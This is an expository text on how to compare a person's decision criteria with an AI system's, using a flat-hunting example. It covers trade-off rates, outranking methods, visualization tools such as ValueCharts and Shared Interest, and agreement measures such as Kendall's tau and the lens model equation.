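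Weights can be misleading, as a study of sites for a nuclear power plant in the north-western United States shows. Consultants scored nine sites on six criteria, and *Comparison of two decision-aid models applied to a nuclear power plant* (Roy and Bouyssou, 1986) later reworked the analysis by a different method. The consultants gave cost a weight of 0.400 and the health and safety of the surrounding population 0.358, which look almost equal. But the safety scale ran from 0 to 0.2 on an index of the population at risk, and all nine sites lay between 0.011 and 0.057, less than a quarter of that range. The differences in cost covered about 40% of its value scale. Among these sites, cost could therefore change a site's total score by about twice as much as safety could.

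Curved value functions complicate the conversion because the rate depends on the starting level. Suppose the AI system kept its weight of 0.4 for area but valued space like the tenant who mainly wants to avoid a flat of only 30 square metres. Between 30 and 40 square metres, it would pay 48 euros for each extra square metre. Between 60 and 75, it would pay 6.40 euros, the same as the person's rate. The analyst should calculate the rate at several levels, including the sizes of the flats on offer.

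Rent is a good common unit only if it matters to both judges. If it hardly matters to one of them, as price hardly mattered to Gemini when it chose for a business traveller, the analyst can use commuting minutes instead. One square metre is then worth 40 seconds of commuting to the person and two minutes to the AI system. If the analyst gets a rate by asking people directly, it also needs to be checked against their choices, because anchoring may bias answers to trade-off questions. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) examines this problem.

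Total scores also need converting, because each total is on its own scale. Flat D's scores of 0.65 with the person and 0.64 with the system therefore don't show that they value D equally. To compare the totals, the analyst can find the rent that would make a flat with D's commute and floor area as good as each of the other flats. For B, this rent is 1,120 euros a month for the person and 1,240 for the system. For C, it is 1,212 for the person and 1,100 for the system. Once D is gone, the person therefore prefers B to C by 92 euros a month, while the system prefers C to B by 140.

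### Matching criteria and their measures

These calculations assume that the analyst has paired the criteria correctly, which is often the harder job. One of a person's criteria may correspond to several features of a trained predictor. For example, "commute" might correspond to distance from the centre, distance to the nearest station and the number of lines that stop there. Comparing the person's weight on commute with the predictor's weight on any one of these would understate how much the predictor responds to location. It is better to give a test flat a different real address, so that all three features change together, and find the change in rent that restores the original prediction.

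One feature can also stand for several human criteria. A predictor that uses postcodes may be responding to travel time, noise and the area's reputation at once. The postcode's weight alone can't show how much of it belongs to each criterion, so the analyst has to compare flats that share a postcode but differ in noise. If the predictor treats them alike, it has no separate criterion for noise.

If one side lacks a criterion, its trade-off rate on that side is zero. Suppose the flat hunter would pay 160 euros more a month to avoid the tram line. Adding quiet to the list changes the person's weights to 0.45 for rent, 0.27 for commute, 0.18 for area and 0.09 for quiet. The three old weights all fall, although the person trades rent, minutes and space exactly as before. The existing trade-off rates stay the same, and quiet is added at 160 euros for the person and zero for the AI system.

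Criteria can also share a name but use different proxies, as when a listings site measures the commute by straight-line distance rather than by travel time. Suppose the site's scoring treats each kilometre closer to the centre as worth 32 euros of rent. If each kilometre adds four minutes to the journey, a minute is worth 8 euros. Along a fast metro line, where a kilometre adds two minutes, a minute is worth 16 euros. In a poorly connected district, where a kilometre adds eight minutes, a minute is worth 4 euros. A single average rate would hide these differences. Before comparing weights, the analyst can compare each judge's raw measurements for the same 20 listings. If the two measures rank the listings in clearly different orders, they are different criteria and should have separate entries.

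The choice of proxy can matter more than the weights. One criterion for the power plant was the loss of salmon in nearby rivers. Roy and Bouyssou measured it both by the number of fish lost and by a formula that made each lost fish count for more in a river with a smaller stock. They ran their analysis with more than 100 sets of parameters, varying the importance of the criteria and several thresholds. The choice between the two salmon measures affected the results more than anything else they varied.

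### Criteria written by language models

When a language model writes its own list of criteria, someone has to judge how well that list matches a human one. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) compares such lists on legal questions, such as whether a judge must disclose a link to a former clerk. Ten pairs of law students each worked on two of five types of question, writing down criteria and weighting them with the analytic hierarchy process. The researchers then merged the students' criteria into one short list for each type of question.

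Four language models answered 75 of the questions by setting criteria, weighting them and making a decision. Each model did this in three ways: with a single prompt, in a three-step conversation, and with a separate agent for each step. A fifth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then judged which method's criteria were closest to the human list. For GPT-4o-mini, it chose the three-step conversation 40 times, the separate agents 22 times and the single prompt 13 times. It also chose the three-step conversation most often for Mistral and Llama 3, but narrowly favored the separate agents for Qwen2.5.

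These results rank the methods but don't show whether any of them produced criteria like the students'. The judge had to name a winner for every question, even if all three lists were poor. Han and colleagues report no check of the judge's choices against people's, and the judge may have favoured longer lists. They suggest that the three-step method won because of its "broad coverage", but a broad enough list will include the students' criteria whatever else it contains. In a better test, people would match the lists without knowing who wrote them, and count both the human criteria each list missed and the extra ones it added. The test would also include a list from another pair of students, to show how close one human list comes to another.

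The human standard was also unreliable. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations as invalid or inconsistent. They also merged "transparency" and "professional neutrality" into "conflict of interest", though these are arguably different criteria. A model that listed transparency could therefore get no credit for it, even if some students had listed it too. The researchers didn't compare the models' weights with the students', and such a comparison would have been hard to interpret because neither set came with ranges.

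The three-step conversation produced the closest criteria, but with GPT-4o-mini it matched the students' decisions 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the single prompt. This may be another case of agreeing on outcomes without aligning on criteria, but an unreliable judge could produce the same pattern.

*RubricBench* (2026) had people use the criteria instead of relying on a model's opinion of how similar they were. Two annotators chose the better of two AI answers in 100 cases, following a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging an answer. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. A Gemini model acting as the judge was right 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with Gemini's, which is little better than guessing. Two annotators are very few, but the drop is large, and it shows that the model's criteria led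 even human judges to different decisions.

### Legal limits and other criteria without a rate

In one *RubricBench* case, a model-written rubric ranked literal compliance with the user's instructions above safety, so content that broke the rules passed. Safety should have been a limit, but the rubric let other merits outweigh it. The students' merged list for judicial ethics could lead to the same mistake, because it includes "compliance with law" as one of three criteria to weigh.

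Suppose the flat hunter finds a basement where the city does not allow anyone to live. A lower rent would not make it legal, but if a system gave legality a weight of 0.3 and shrank its other weights to make room, it would treat illegality as a drawback worth 857 euros a month, which a large, cheap basement could outweigh. Legal limits therefore belong on a separate list, without weights. The analyst compares them by checking whether both judges apply the same limits and whether either ever breaks them.

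A strict limit can be hard to tell from a very heavy weight, since both lead to refusals in ordinary cases. We can find out which one the system is using by continuing to improve everything else about the rejected flat. If the system eventually accepts it, the criterion has a trade-off rate, however high. If the system still refuses a free flat of 80 square metres next to the office, the criterion is probably a strict limit.

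Other criteria lack a rate only because they have no natural unit. The power plant study described eight levels of damage to wildlife and seven levels of social disruption in concrete terms, and about ten experts chose the level they expected at each site. An analyst could describe five levels of neighbourhood character in the same way and have the person and the AI system each assign a level to the same streets. This would separate disagreement about what a street is like from disagreement about how much its character matters. The analyst could then ask how much rent a move from one level to the next is worth.

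Some people will refuse to answer that question for certain criteria, such as their children's safety on the way to school. If pressed, they would give a number they don't believe. It is better to leave such a criterion without a number, show the person and the system the same pairs of flats that differ on it, and compare only their choices.

### Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses

Some decision analysts think the problem extends beyond a few awkward criteria. The French mathematician Bernard Roy and his colleagues have developed outranking methods since the 1960s, partly because they object to full compensation between criteria. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the objection with two options scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has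 the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, although it is far behind on the fourth criterion and only slightly ahead on the others.

ELECTRE, the best-known family of outranking methods, compares options in pairs. One option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough weight, and if it is not worse by more than a set veto threshold on any other criterion. Differences below a separate threshold count as ties. With a veto threshold of 3 points, the first option cannot outrank the second because it trails by 3.1 on the fourth criterion.

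Weights in ELECTRE work like votes. They don't depend on a criterion's range or unit, and they can't be converted to trade-off rates. Suppose the flat hunter's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were votes, and a flat needed 0.6 to outrank another. D is better than C on rent, while C is better on commute and area, so each gets 0.5 and neither outranks the other, although the additive score put D ahead by 212 euros a month. An ELECTRE model's weights therefore mean something different from a person's swing weights, even when the numbers are identical.

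The two approaches can lead to different advice. In the power plant study, both ranked site S3 first, but they disagreed about S1, which was the worst site for both safety and salmon and very good on the other four criteria. The consultants' model, which allowed full compensation, ranked S1 third of nine, while ELECTRE put it near the bottom. Roy and Bouyssou warn against reading much into the agreement on S3, which looked good by any method, as flat D does.

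Defenders of additive scores reply that an analyst can deal with unacceptable weaknesses before adding up the scores. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and eliminating options that fall below it. It also points out that outranking only ranks the options, so nobody can weigh the size of a benefit against its cost. *Multi-criteria analysis* prefers additive scores because they are more transparent and leave a clearer record of how officials decided. It concedes that outranking reflects a political reality, since an option that does badly on even one criterion may provoke enough lobbying to defeat it.

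Figueira and colleagues also acknowledge that in most versions of ELECTRE, adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others, and preferences can run in a circle. They argue that a reversal is useful because it shows that the comparison was never robust. That defence is reasonable when one person is exploring a decision, but reversals are a serious drawback when comparing a person with an AI system. If the two rankings differed, the analyst couldn't easily tell whether the judges' criteria or the other flats on the list caused the difference.

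Additive scores with separate limits are therefore the better default for this purpose. The four-criteria example is also weaker than it looks, because a gap of 0.025 on a 10-point scale is practically a tie. A careful analyst would notice that raising one of the second option's scores from 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the result.

Fixed limits answer only part of the objection, because a veto in ELECTRE, unlike a minimum, depends on what else is available. The flat hunter might accept a 50-minute commute when every other flat is 45 minutes away, but reject it, however low the rent, when another flat is 15 minutes away. Neither a single cut-off nor a constant price per minute describes that person. The analyst would have to record the rule itself, then offer the AI system the same flat alongside different alternatives to test whether it follows the rule.

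## Showing the two sets side by side

Once both sets of criteria are on one scale, the analyst has to show the flat hunter which criteria each judge uses, how each judge weights them, which flats they rank differently, and which criterion causes the difference. Two total scores for each flat would show that the judges disagree about B and C, but wouldn't explain why.

A short table can show criteria and weights, with one row per criterion and one column per judge. A criterion that only one judge uses should still have a row, with a zero in the other judge's column, because people easily overlook what isn't on the page. The table should give trade-off rates instead of raw weights and, for a language model, the range of each rate across prompt wordings.

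Changes in rank are easy to misread. The person ranks the flats D, B, A, C, and the system ranks them D, C, B, A. Three flats change places, but only because C moves past the other two. Both rank B above A. Comparing the flats in pairs shows that the rankings differ on only two of the six pairs, A with C and B with C. A display that marked each flat by the number of places it moved would wrongly suggest that the order of A and B was also in dispute.

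### Finding the criterion behind a disagreement

When two judges use the same value functions, each criterion's part in their disagreement over B and C is

(person's weight − AI system's weight) × (B's value − C's value).

For area, this is (0.2 − 0.4) × (0.4 − 0.9), or 0.10. The table shows how much each criterion adds to B's lead over C, so a negative number favours C.

| | Person | AI system | Difference in score | Difference in euros a month |
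|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | +0.1875 | +0.15 | +0.0375 | 0 |
| Commute | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −8 |
| Area | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +240 |
| B's lead over C | +0.0575 | −0.07 | +0.1275 | +232 |

The person scores B above C by 0.0575, and the system scores C above B by 0.07, so the two differ by 0.1275. Area adds 0.10 to this difference and rent adds 0.0375. The commute reduces it by 0.01, because C is closer to work and the person gives the commute more weight than the system does.

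The share of the disagreement that rent explains depends on the unit. Expressed as percentages, these figures give rent a share of 29%. In euros, rent explains none of the disagreement, since both judges count a 300-euro difference as 300 euros. In minutes of commuting, rent would even narrow the gap slightly. Area is by far the largest cause in all three units, so a display can safely tell the flat hunter that area is the main cause, but it shouldn't attach an exact share to rent.

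You can also check the cause by giving the system the tenant's trade-off rates one at a time. It still recommends C, by 148 euros a month, when given the tenant's rate for commuting, but switches to B, by 100 euros, when given the tenant's rate for space. This gives the tenant a usable explanation. The system recommends C because its rate for an extra square metre is 16 euros a month, while the tenant's is 6.40, and it would recommend B if its rate fell below 10.40.

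If the value functions differ, the breakdown has to use each judge's own values, and the display needs to show the functions as well as the weights. For example, with the earlier curved value function for area, the system would prefer B to C even though its weights were the same.

### Stacked bars for weights and scores

The best-known displays for weighted choices use stacked bars. *Interactive Visualization for Group Decision-Analysis* (Bajracharya, Carenini and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them, ValueCharts. Each criterion has a row and each alternative has a column. The height of a row represents the criterion's weight, and colour fills each cell in proportion to the alternative's score, so the coloured height is weight times score. At the top, the tool stacks the coloured parts of each column into one bar showing the alternative's total score.

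On a chart 100 millimetres high, the person's rent row would be 50 millimetres tall, and flat D would fill 37.5 of them. D's commute would add 15 millimetres and its area 12, making a bar of 64.5 millimetres. The user can make a row taller and watch the totals change, or sort the alternatives by one criterion.

ValueCharts sets its initial weights from the user's ranking of the criteria. For three criteria, the standard formula always gives about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, however much the criteria differ in importance to the user. The user can then adjust the weights. If the flat hunter skipped that step, a comparison with the AI system would partly reflect the formula.

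LineUp, a tool by Gratzl, Streit and colleagues (2013), uses much the same idea turned on its side, with alternatives as rows and weights as column widths. (Podium also uses a table, but infers the weights from the rows a user drags.) LineUp can also place two rankings next to each other and draw a line between each item's two positions, which makes a slope graph. For the flats, C's line would cross those of A and B, which would run parallel, so the flat hunter could see at once that only C had moved relative to the rest.

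ValueCharts and LineUp are designed for comparing options. An analyst could still draw one chart for each judge, but the flat hunter would have to do some arithmetic to find the cause of the disagreement. C's area bar is 10 millimetres taller than B's on the person's chart and 20 millimetres taller on the system's. The flat hunter would have to notice both gaps, then make the same comparison for rent and commute. A separate bar chart of the "difference" column in the table above would be easier to read.

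Stacked bars also work only if the judge adds up scores, which some ranking methods don't do. TOPSIS, for example, ranks alternatives by how close they are to an ideal alternative and how far they are from the worst one. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) proposes a display for this method that places each alternative on a plane according to a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation. The display stays two-dimensional however many criteria there are, and a different expert's weights produce a different picture. But a point's position doesn't show which criterion put it there. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) notes that decision makers tend to dislike displays that compress many criteria into two dimensions, because they can't read off how an alternative does on any one criterion.

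### Displays built for groups

Bajracharya and colleagues extended ValueCharts to compare people. In Group ValueCharts, each cell contains a bar for every member of the group, in that member's colour. The bar's outline shows the weight the member gives the criterion, and the filled part shows the alternative's weighted score. An analyst could enter the AI system as another member. In C's cell for area, the person's bar would have an outline of 0.2, filled to 0.18, and the system's would have an outline of 0.4, filled to 0.36.

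After trying a first version, users asked to see the group's average scores and where its members disagreed most. The average is a poor summary when one member is an AI system. Averaging the two judges' scores gives 0.551 for C and 0.545 for B, so C would come second, although the person ranks it last. Averaging also gives the system's scores half the weight in a decision that the person has to answer for. Even among colleagues, the average had limited appeal. When people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would be happy with the option that had the highest average, the group means ranged from 2.8 to 3.5.

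The tool shows disagreement by shading the cells of a heat map according to weights, scores or the product of the two. This can also mislead. If the shading represented the difference between the two judges' weighted scores, the darkest cell would be C's area, at 0.18. But the commute cells for B and C would also be fairly dark, at 0.08 and 0.09, although the commute contributes almost nothing to the disagreement over these two flats. The person gives both flats extra credit for their short commutes, which nearly cancels out when they choose between them. A heat map of individual cells therefore shows well where scores differ, but not which criterion would change the choice.

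Bajracharya and colleagues tried the tool on two real decisions: how to manage rainwater at a university building site, and which software a company should license. Five people from the university and six from the company completed the survey. They agreed that the tool helped them identify agreements and disagreements, with mean ratings of 4.2 and 3.8 for the average view and 4.7 and 4.5 for the view that showed each member separately. However, both groups saw the average view first, so they had more time to learn the tool and discuss the decision before they saw each member separately. No group worked without the tool.

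The charts gave people something specific to discuss. At the university, the director who would make the final decision confirmed that everyone preferred the same two options, then asked about the differences between them. One participant had expected a clear winner and was surprised by how close the two were. A participant from the company warned that people could misread the charts and argue "under false premises".

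*ConsensUs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) also presents a display for comparing people, which highlights where members of a group agree and disagree. According to the project's description (HCI-VIS Lab, *ConsensUs*, 2020), discussion alone may not let groups pinpoint a fundamental disagreement when the decision involves many criteria that nobody has made explicit. The same problem can arise with an AI adviser, which can discuss a flat at length without mentioning how much more rent it would accept for extra space. But in the flat example, the two judges give identical ratings and differ only in their weights, so a display that compared only their ratings of each flat on each criterion would show no disagreement.

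### The weights over which a ranking holds

Both judges' weights are uncertain, so the flat hunter also needs to know how much the weights would have to change to change the ranking. *WeightLifter* (Pajer, Streit and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for this, designed to help one decision maker compare options when unsure of the weights. The user can explore the possible weights for up to ten criteria, find the region in which a given option ranks high, and remove options that don't rank high enough under any plausible weights.

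With three criteria, all the possible weights fit inside a triangle, and each flat comes first in some part of it. C comes first in 55% of the triangle, D in 31%, A in 7% and B in 6%. The person ranks C last, but its large share might make it look like the safest choice. The percentages treat all weights as equally likely, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the criteria, just as the weights do. The display is useful only if it is limited to weights the person considers plausible, such as those compatible with both their stated weights and their choices.

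An analyst could adapt the display by marking both judges' weights as points in the triangle and drawing a straight line between them. Along the line from the person to the AI system, C overtakes A after 17% of the distance and B after 45%, while D stays first throughout. A small change in the person's weights would therefore reverse their preference for A over C, but it would take a larger change to reverse their preference for B over C. If the person isn't sure of their weights to within a few hundredths, the display should mark the disagreement about A and C as uncertain.

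### Criteria missing from both lists

The displays so far compare criteria that somebody has already listed, so the flat hunter's list and the system's can match perfectly even if both omit noise. *CritLens*, which has a language model draft the criteria, uses customer reviews to look for missing ones.

The system divides the reviews into short passages and arranges them on a map, with passages of similar meaning close together. A language model then judges whether each cluster of passages relates to any of the current criteria. Clusters that relate to none of them appear in grey. The user can circle a grey area to see a summary and suggestions for new criteria, and then decides whether to add any. In reviews of rented buildings, complaints about trams might form a grey area and lead the flat hunter to add quiet to the list.

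In one case study, a purchasing manager who had advised on the design looked for printers for a remote team. The first set of criteria covered 59.1% of the review passages. The manager selected 158 uncovered passages, found that most were about clogged or broken printheads, and added printhead reliability as a criterion. The second-ranked printer then moved into first place. After 13 rounds of changes, coverage had risen to 68.3%. The search can also expose criteria that match no reviews, as it did for four of the model's criteria, including meeting facilities, when a management professor used the tool to choose hotels in Paris. The professor deleted all four.

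The change in the printer ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. To score a product on a criterion, CritLens averages the overall star ratings of the reviews that mention it. Someone might praise a printer's printhead but give the printer one star because the scanner failed, and that rating would lower the printer's printhead score. Adding a criterion can therefore change the ranking for reasons that have little to do with the criterion. It's also hard to tell how much the tool helped users, because the eight people in the user study didn't compare it with another tool. They rated its help in discovering criteria 4.13 out of 5 on average, but were less satisfied with the keyword labels on the map, which one participant said left them guessing.

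CritLens compares options using criteria that a language model drafts and a person edits. This process produces one set of criteria, so it doesn't show how the person's own set would have differed unless an analyst has collected that set first.

### Where a person and a model look

For images, *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares people and AI systems more directly. It uses a saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, to find the parts of an image that matter to a model, then compares them with the parts a person has marked.

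Suppose an AI system rates flats from photos and gives one a low score because of damp. A person marks 1,000 pixels around the damp patch. The saliency method picks out 800 pixels, 600 of which lie inside the marked area. Shared Interest calculates three measures from these numbers:

- ground truth coverage, the share of the person's pixels that matter to the model: 600/1,000, or 0.6;
- saliency coverage, the share of the model's pixels that the person marked: 600/800, or 0.75;
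- intersection over union, the pixels in both sets divided by the pixels in either: 600/1,200, or 0.5.

Boggust and colleagues define eight patterns by combining these measures with whether the model's prediction was correct. They call a case "human aligned" when the overlap is high and the prediction is correct. When the prediction is correct but the overlap is low, the model may be relying on the background. For example, one model recognised a snowmobile from a helmet. Users can sort thousands of images by pattern instead of inspecting them one at a time.

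A dermatologist spent 30 minutes using the tool to examine a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model's balanced accuracy was 82%, and the dermatologist began to trust it after seeing correct predictions based on the lesion itself. But the tool also showed many images in which the model had relied on the surrounding skin or on artefacts in the photo. Some of those artefacts appeared only in the dataset's benign images, so relying on them helped the model on that dataset but would fail in a clinic. The dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." The example shows that such a display can expose correct answers reached for bad reasons, although it involved only one doctor.

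Low overlap doesn't always mean the model is relying on the wrong parts of the input. The dermatologist was interested to see the model use skin just outside the lesion, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The human annotations can also be at fault. A machine-learning researcher who used the tool on beer reviews found some that were incomplete or incorrect.

High overlap doesn't guarantee shared criteria either. In one image, the model looked at the same truck as the person who labelled it, but called it a pickup when the label was "snowplow". A doctor and a model may look at the same lesion while one judges its colour and the other its border. The measures also ignore how much each feature counts and whether it counts for or against. In the flats example, both judges use rent, commute and area, so all three measures equal 1, even though the judges disagree about C.

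Both halves of the comparison have further problems. The human half consists of outlines drawn around a lesion or an object, which show where it is but not which parts of it a person used to decide. The model half comes from saliency methods, and researchers dispute whether these represent a model's behaviour faithfully. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that dispute but treat it as a separate question. For a choice among flats, overlap can help reveal that one side uses a criterion the other ignores, but the analyst still needs trade-off rates to compare the criteria they share.

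### Evidence from users

Few of the available tools could show such a comparison without changes. In *From Information to Choice*, Oral and colleagues reviewed 88 visualization tools for decisions, drawn from leading conferences and journals. Most displayed alternatives and criteria well but gave users limited ways to change them. Few included the user's preferences at all, and a tool that doesn't record a person's weights can't compare them with an AI system's. According to Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, only 5 of the 88 integrated AI methods. The review dates from 2023, so it doesn't cover newer tools such as CritLens.

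Controlled comparisons of displays are also rare. In a 2017 experiment, Evanthia Dimara and colleagues asked people to choose holiday packages using tables and two other common designs, parallel coordinates, in which each alternative is a line that crosses an axis for every criterion, and scatterplot matrices, which plot the criteria against each other two at a time. The three designs did about equally well on most measures, including how well people's choices matched their stated preferences, but people decided faster with tables. Bajracharya and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that tables like ValueCharts are superior to the other two designs, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support. The faster decisions are a reason to start with a table, though the experiment tested how people compare options, not how they compare two judges' criteria.

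The studies of the individual tools are less informative. Gratzl and colleagues report that LineUp's users solved complex ranking tasks quickly. Pajer and colleagues present a usage scenario for WeightLifter from automotive engineering, along with qualitative feedback from users.

Researchers have built many of these tools for engineers and planners, but people facing a decision for the first time may need different help. Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making*, studied students taking out loans and people with little experience of looking for work. They first interviewed people about how they were making the decision. The 12 people in the loan interviews were aged 20 to 25, and nine were borrowing while three were about to start repaying. The researchers then gave participants simple interactive tables for comparing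 their options and asked them to think aloud.

At first, participants focused on what was immediate and easy to quantify, such as whether they could afford the monthly repayments or whether a job met a yes-or-no requirement. They overlooked long-term consequences and less tangible trade-offs. With the tables, they compared options more systematically and noticed criteria they had neglected. The studies were exploratory and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking aloud with a researcher present.

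Given these results, an inexperienced person's first list of criteria is probably incomplete. Next to a language model's longer list, it would appear to show many disagreements, when the person may not have considered those criteria yet. The display should distinguish "not considered" from "considered and given no weight", because a zero in a table could mean either.

None of these studies compared a side-by-side display of a person's and an AI system's decision criteria with any alternative. Group ValueCharts and ConsensUs compare people with one another, and the case studies of Shared Interest had no control group. It is therefore unknown whether a breakdown like the one for B and C would help people understand an AI adviser better than two total scores would.

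Researchers could test this with an adviser whose weights they set themselves, so they know the true cause of every disagreement. Half the participants would see only the two judges' total scores for each flat, and the other half would also see the breakdown by criterion. All participants would then name the criterion behind a disagreement and predict which flat the adviser would choose from a new pair. The new pair matters because someone can read "area" off a chart without understanding how much rent the adviser would trade for it.

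## Measuring how closely the criteria agree

A side-by-side display shows the flat hunter that the AI system gives more weight to space than they do. Someone who wants to compare two AI advisers, or check whether an update has changed one of them, also needs to know how closely each adviser's criteria match their own. Researchers use several measures for this, and the results for the four flats differ widely. Some suggest that the person's and the system's criteria are nearly identical, and others that they have little in common.

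### Eight measures for four flats

| Measure | Result for the flats | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | Yes (flat D) | Will both pick the same flat from this list? |
| Pairs in the same order | 4 of 6 | How often do they agree on which of two flats is better? |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | How similar are the rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical)? |
| Correlation of total scores | 0.55 | Do the two judges' scores rise and fall together across these flats? |
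| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.92 | Are the weights in similar proportions? |
| Mean absolute difference in weights | 0.13 | How far apart are the weights on average? |
| Ratio of trade-off rates | 1.2 for a minute, 2.5 for a square metre | On which criterion do the judges differ, and by how much? |
| Loss from following the system | 0 with D available, 92 € a month without it | What does the system's advice cost the person, by the person's own criteria? |

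Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two judges order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For the flats, that is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses tau to compare language models' ratings of school lessons with experts' ratings and with students' learning gains. Tau needs only the order of the alternatives, so it works even when nobody knows either judge's weights.

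A variant called tau-b allows for ties. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs ordered alike, Q the number ordered differently, and X and Y the numbers of pairs that only one judge or only the other considers tied. If the flat hunter couldn't choose between A and B, P would fall from 4 to 3 and tau-b would be 0.18. Indecision about two similar flats would nearly halve the result. Short lists also make tau unreliable. Two random rankings of four flats have a tau of 0.33 or more 38% of the time.

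Cosine similarity treats each judge's weights as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. It multiplies the weights criterion by criterion, adds the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the flats, this is 0.34/(0.616 × 0.6), or 0.92. This score is weak evidence of agreement, because a judge who gave all three criteria equal weight, without knowing anything about this person, would score 0.94. Even a judge who swapped the person's weights for rent and area would score 0.76. The scores are high because every weight is positive, which keeps the arrows from pointing in very different directions.

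Measures based on weights also change with the ranges of the criteria. With the wider rent scale of 400 to 2,000 euros, the cosine similarity rises to 0.96 and the mean difference falls to 0.10, although neither judge's choices change.

Cosine similarity gives some indication of how often the judges' choices differ when the criteria vary independently and by similar amounts on their 0-to-1 scales. If the differences between flats also followed a bell curve, the judges would order about 13% of pairs differently at a similarity of 0.92. They order 33% of the pairs among the four flats differently, because the cheap flats are small and far from work, so choosing between two flats usually involves a trade-off.

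### Similar numbers for different policies

Cosine similarity is more informative when weights can be negative. Weller and Barkett (2026) used it in *Whose Alignment?* to compare language models with two organizations. For one of these, the European Court of Human Rights, they took 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial and described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay. They then fitted weights to the court's decisions and to those of ten models. The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with weights closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across all models and prompts.

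The court's own weights only roughly summarized how it decided, since they separated violations from non-violations with an accuracy score (AUC) of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the features of the cases, so repeating the study with a different coder would be worthwhile.

The other comparison used consumer credit decisions in Germany. On 600 cases, half of them good risks by the bank's records, five models agreed with the bank between 44% and 54% of the time. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Weller and Barkett argue from this that accuracy can hide very different policies. Their own measure also misses the difference, with cosine similarities to the bank of 0.03 and −0.03 for the two models, because the weights reflect which applicants a model prefers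 but not how good an applicant must be to get a loan. For accept-or-reject decisions, an analyst has to compare the approval thresholds separately.

### Separating different rules from inconsistency

All these measures treat each judge as perfectly consistent. People aren't, so a low correlation between a person and an AI system could mean that they follow different rules or that the person applies the same rule inconsistently. Judgment researchers use the lens model equation to separate these two explanations.

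The equation originally compared judgments with reality. In an example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians estimated from biopsy slides how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live, and researchers compared the estimates with the actual survival times. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the version for two judges:

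r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

To apply it, the analyst has both judges rate the same flats and fits a weighted sum to each judge's ratings. The terms are:

- r, the correlation between the two judges' actual ratings;
- G, the correlation between the ratings that the two weighted sums predict, which shows how similar the rules are;
- R₁ and R₂, the correlation between each judge's actual ratings and the predictions of their own weighted sum, which shows how closely they follow it;
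- C, the correlation between the parts of the ratings that the weighted sums fail to predict.

If the AI system follows its formula exactly, R₂ is 1, the last term disappears, and r is G times R₁. A correlation of 0.80 could then come from identical rules and a person with a consistency of 0.80, or from rules with a G of 0.84 and a person with a consistency of 0.95. Changing the system's weights can't improve agreement in the first case, but in the second, the system could reach 0.95 by adopting the person's weights.

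The split also reveals changes that overall agreement misses. Dhami and Olsson describe experiments by Berndt Brehmer, who studied pairs of people trained to use different rules. As the pairs made joint judgments, their rules became more similar, but each person also became less consistent, because people gave up their old rule faster than they learned to apply a new one. As a result, they went on disagreeing almost as much as before. Someone who tracked only the correlation between their judgments would have missed the change in their rules.

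*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks. The judges' mean consistency was 0.80, so an AI system with exactly the same rule as a judge of average consistency would correlate with that judge at only about 0.80. The mean of G was 0.81, falling to 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues. These figures for G aren't a standard for a person and an AI adviser, because they measured how well people's rules matched reality and the paper left out studies that compared one person with another.

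R₁ and R₂ measure how well a weighted sum fits a judge's ratings, not whether the judge would repeat them. If the flat hunter rejects every flat more than 30 minutes from work, a weighted sum will fit poorly even if they apply that rule consistently. If the AI system applies the same cut-off, the similarity will appear in C. But C can also reflect a criterion that both judges use and the analyst left out, and Dhami and Olsson warn that C is hard to interpret. Having the judges rate some flats twice, like repeating pairs for a language model, helps to show whether a poor fit comes from inconsistency or from a rule that isn't a weighted sum. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* makes the related criticism that regression-based lens models capture the results of judging more than the process.

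G also depends on the flats. With the same two sets of weights, it is 0.55 across the four flats in the example but would be 0.92 across flats that vary independently and equally on all three criteria. Brehmer found that people agreed more when the cues were correlated, although their rules had converged less. In a city where the cheap flats were also large and central, almost any two tenants would agree. The equation also needs ratings of many flats, rather than a single choice among four, because the analysis applies to repeated judgments (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021).

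### XChoice and the use of time

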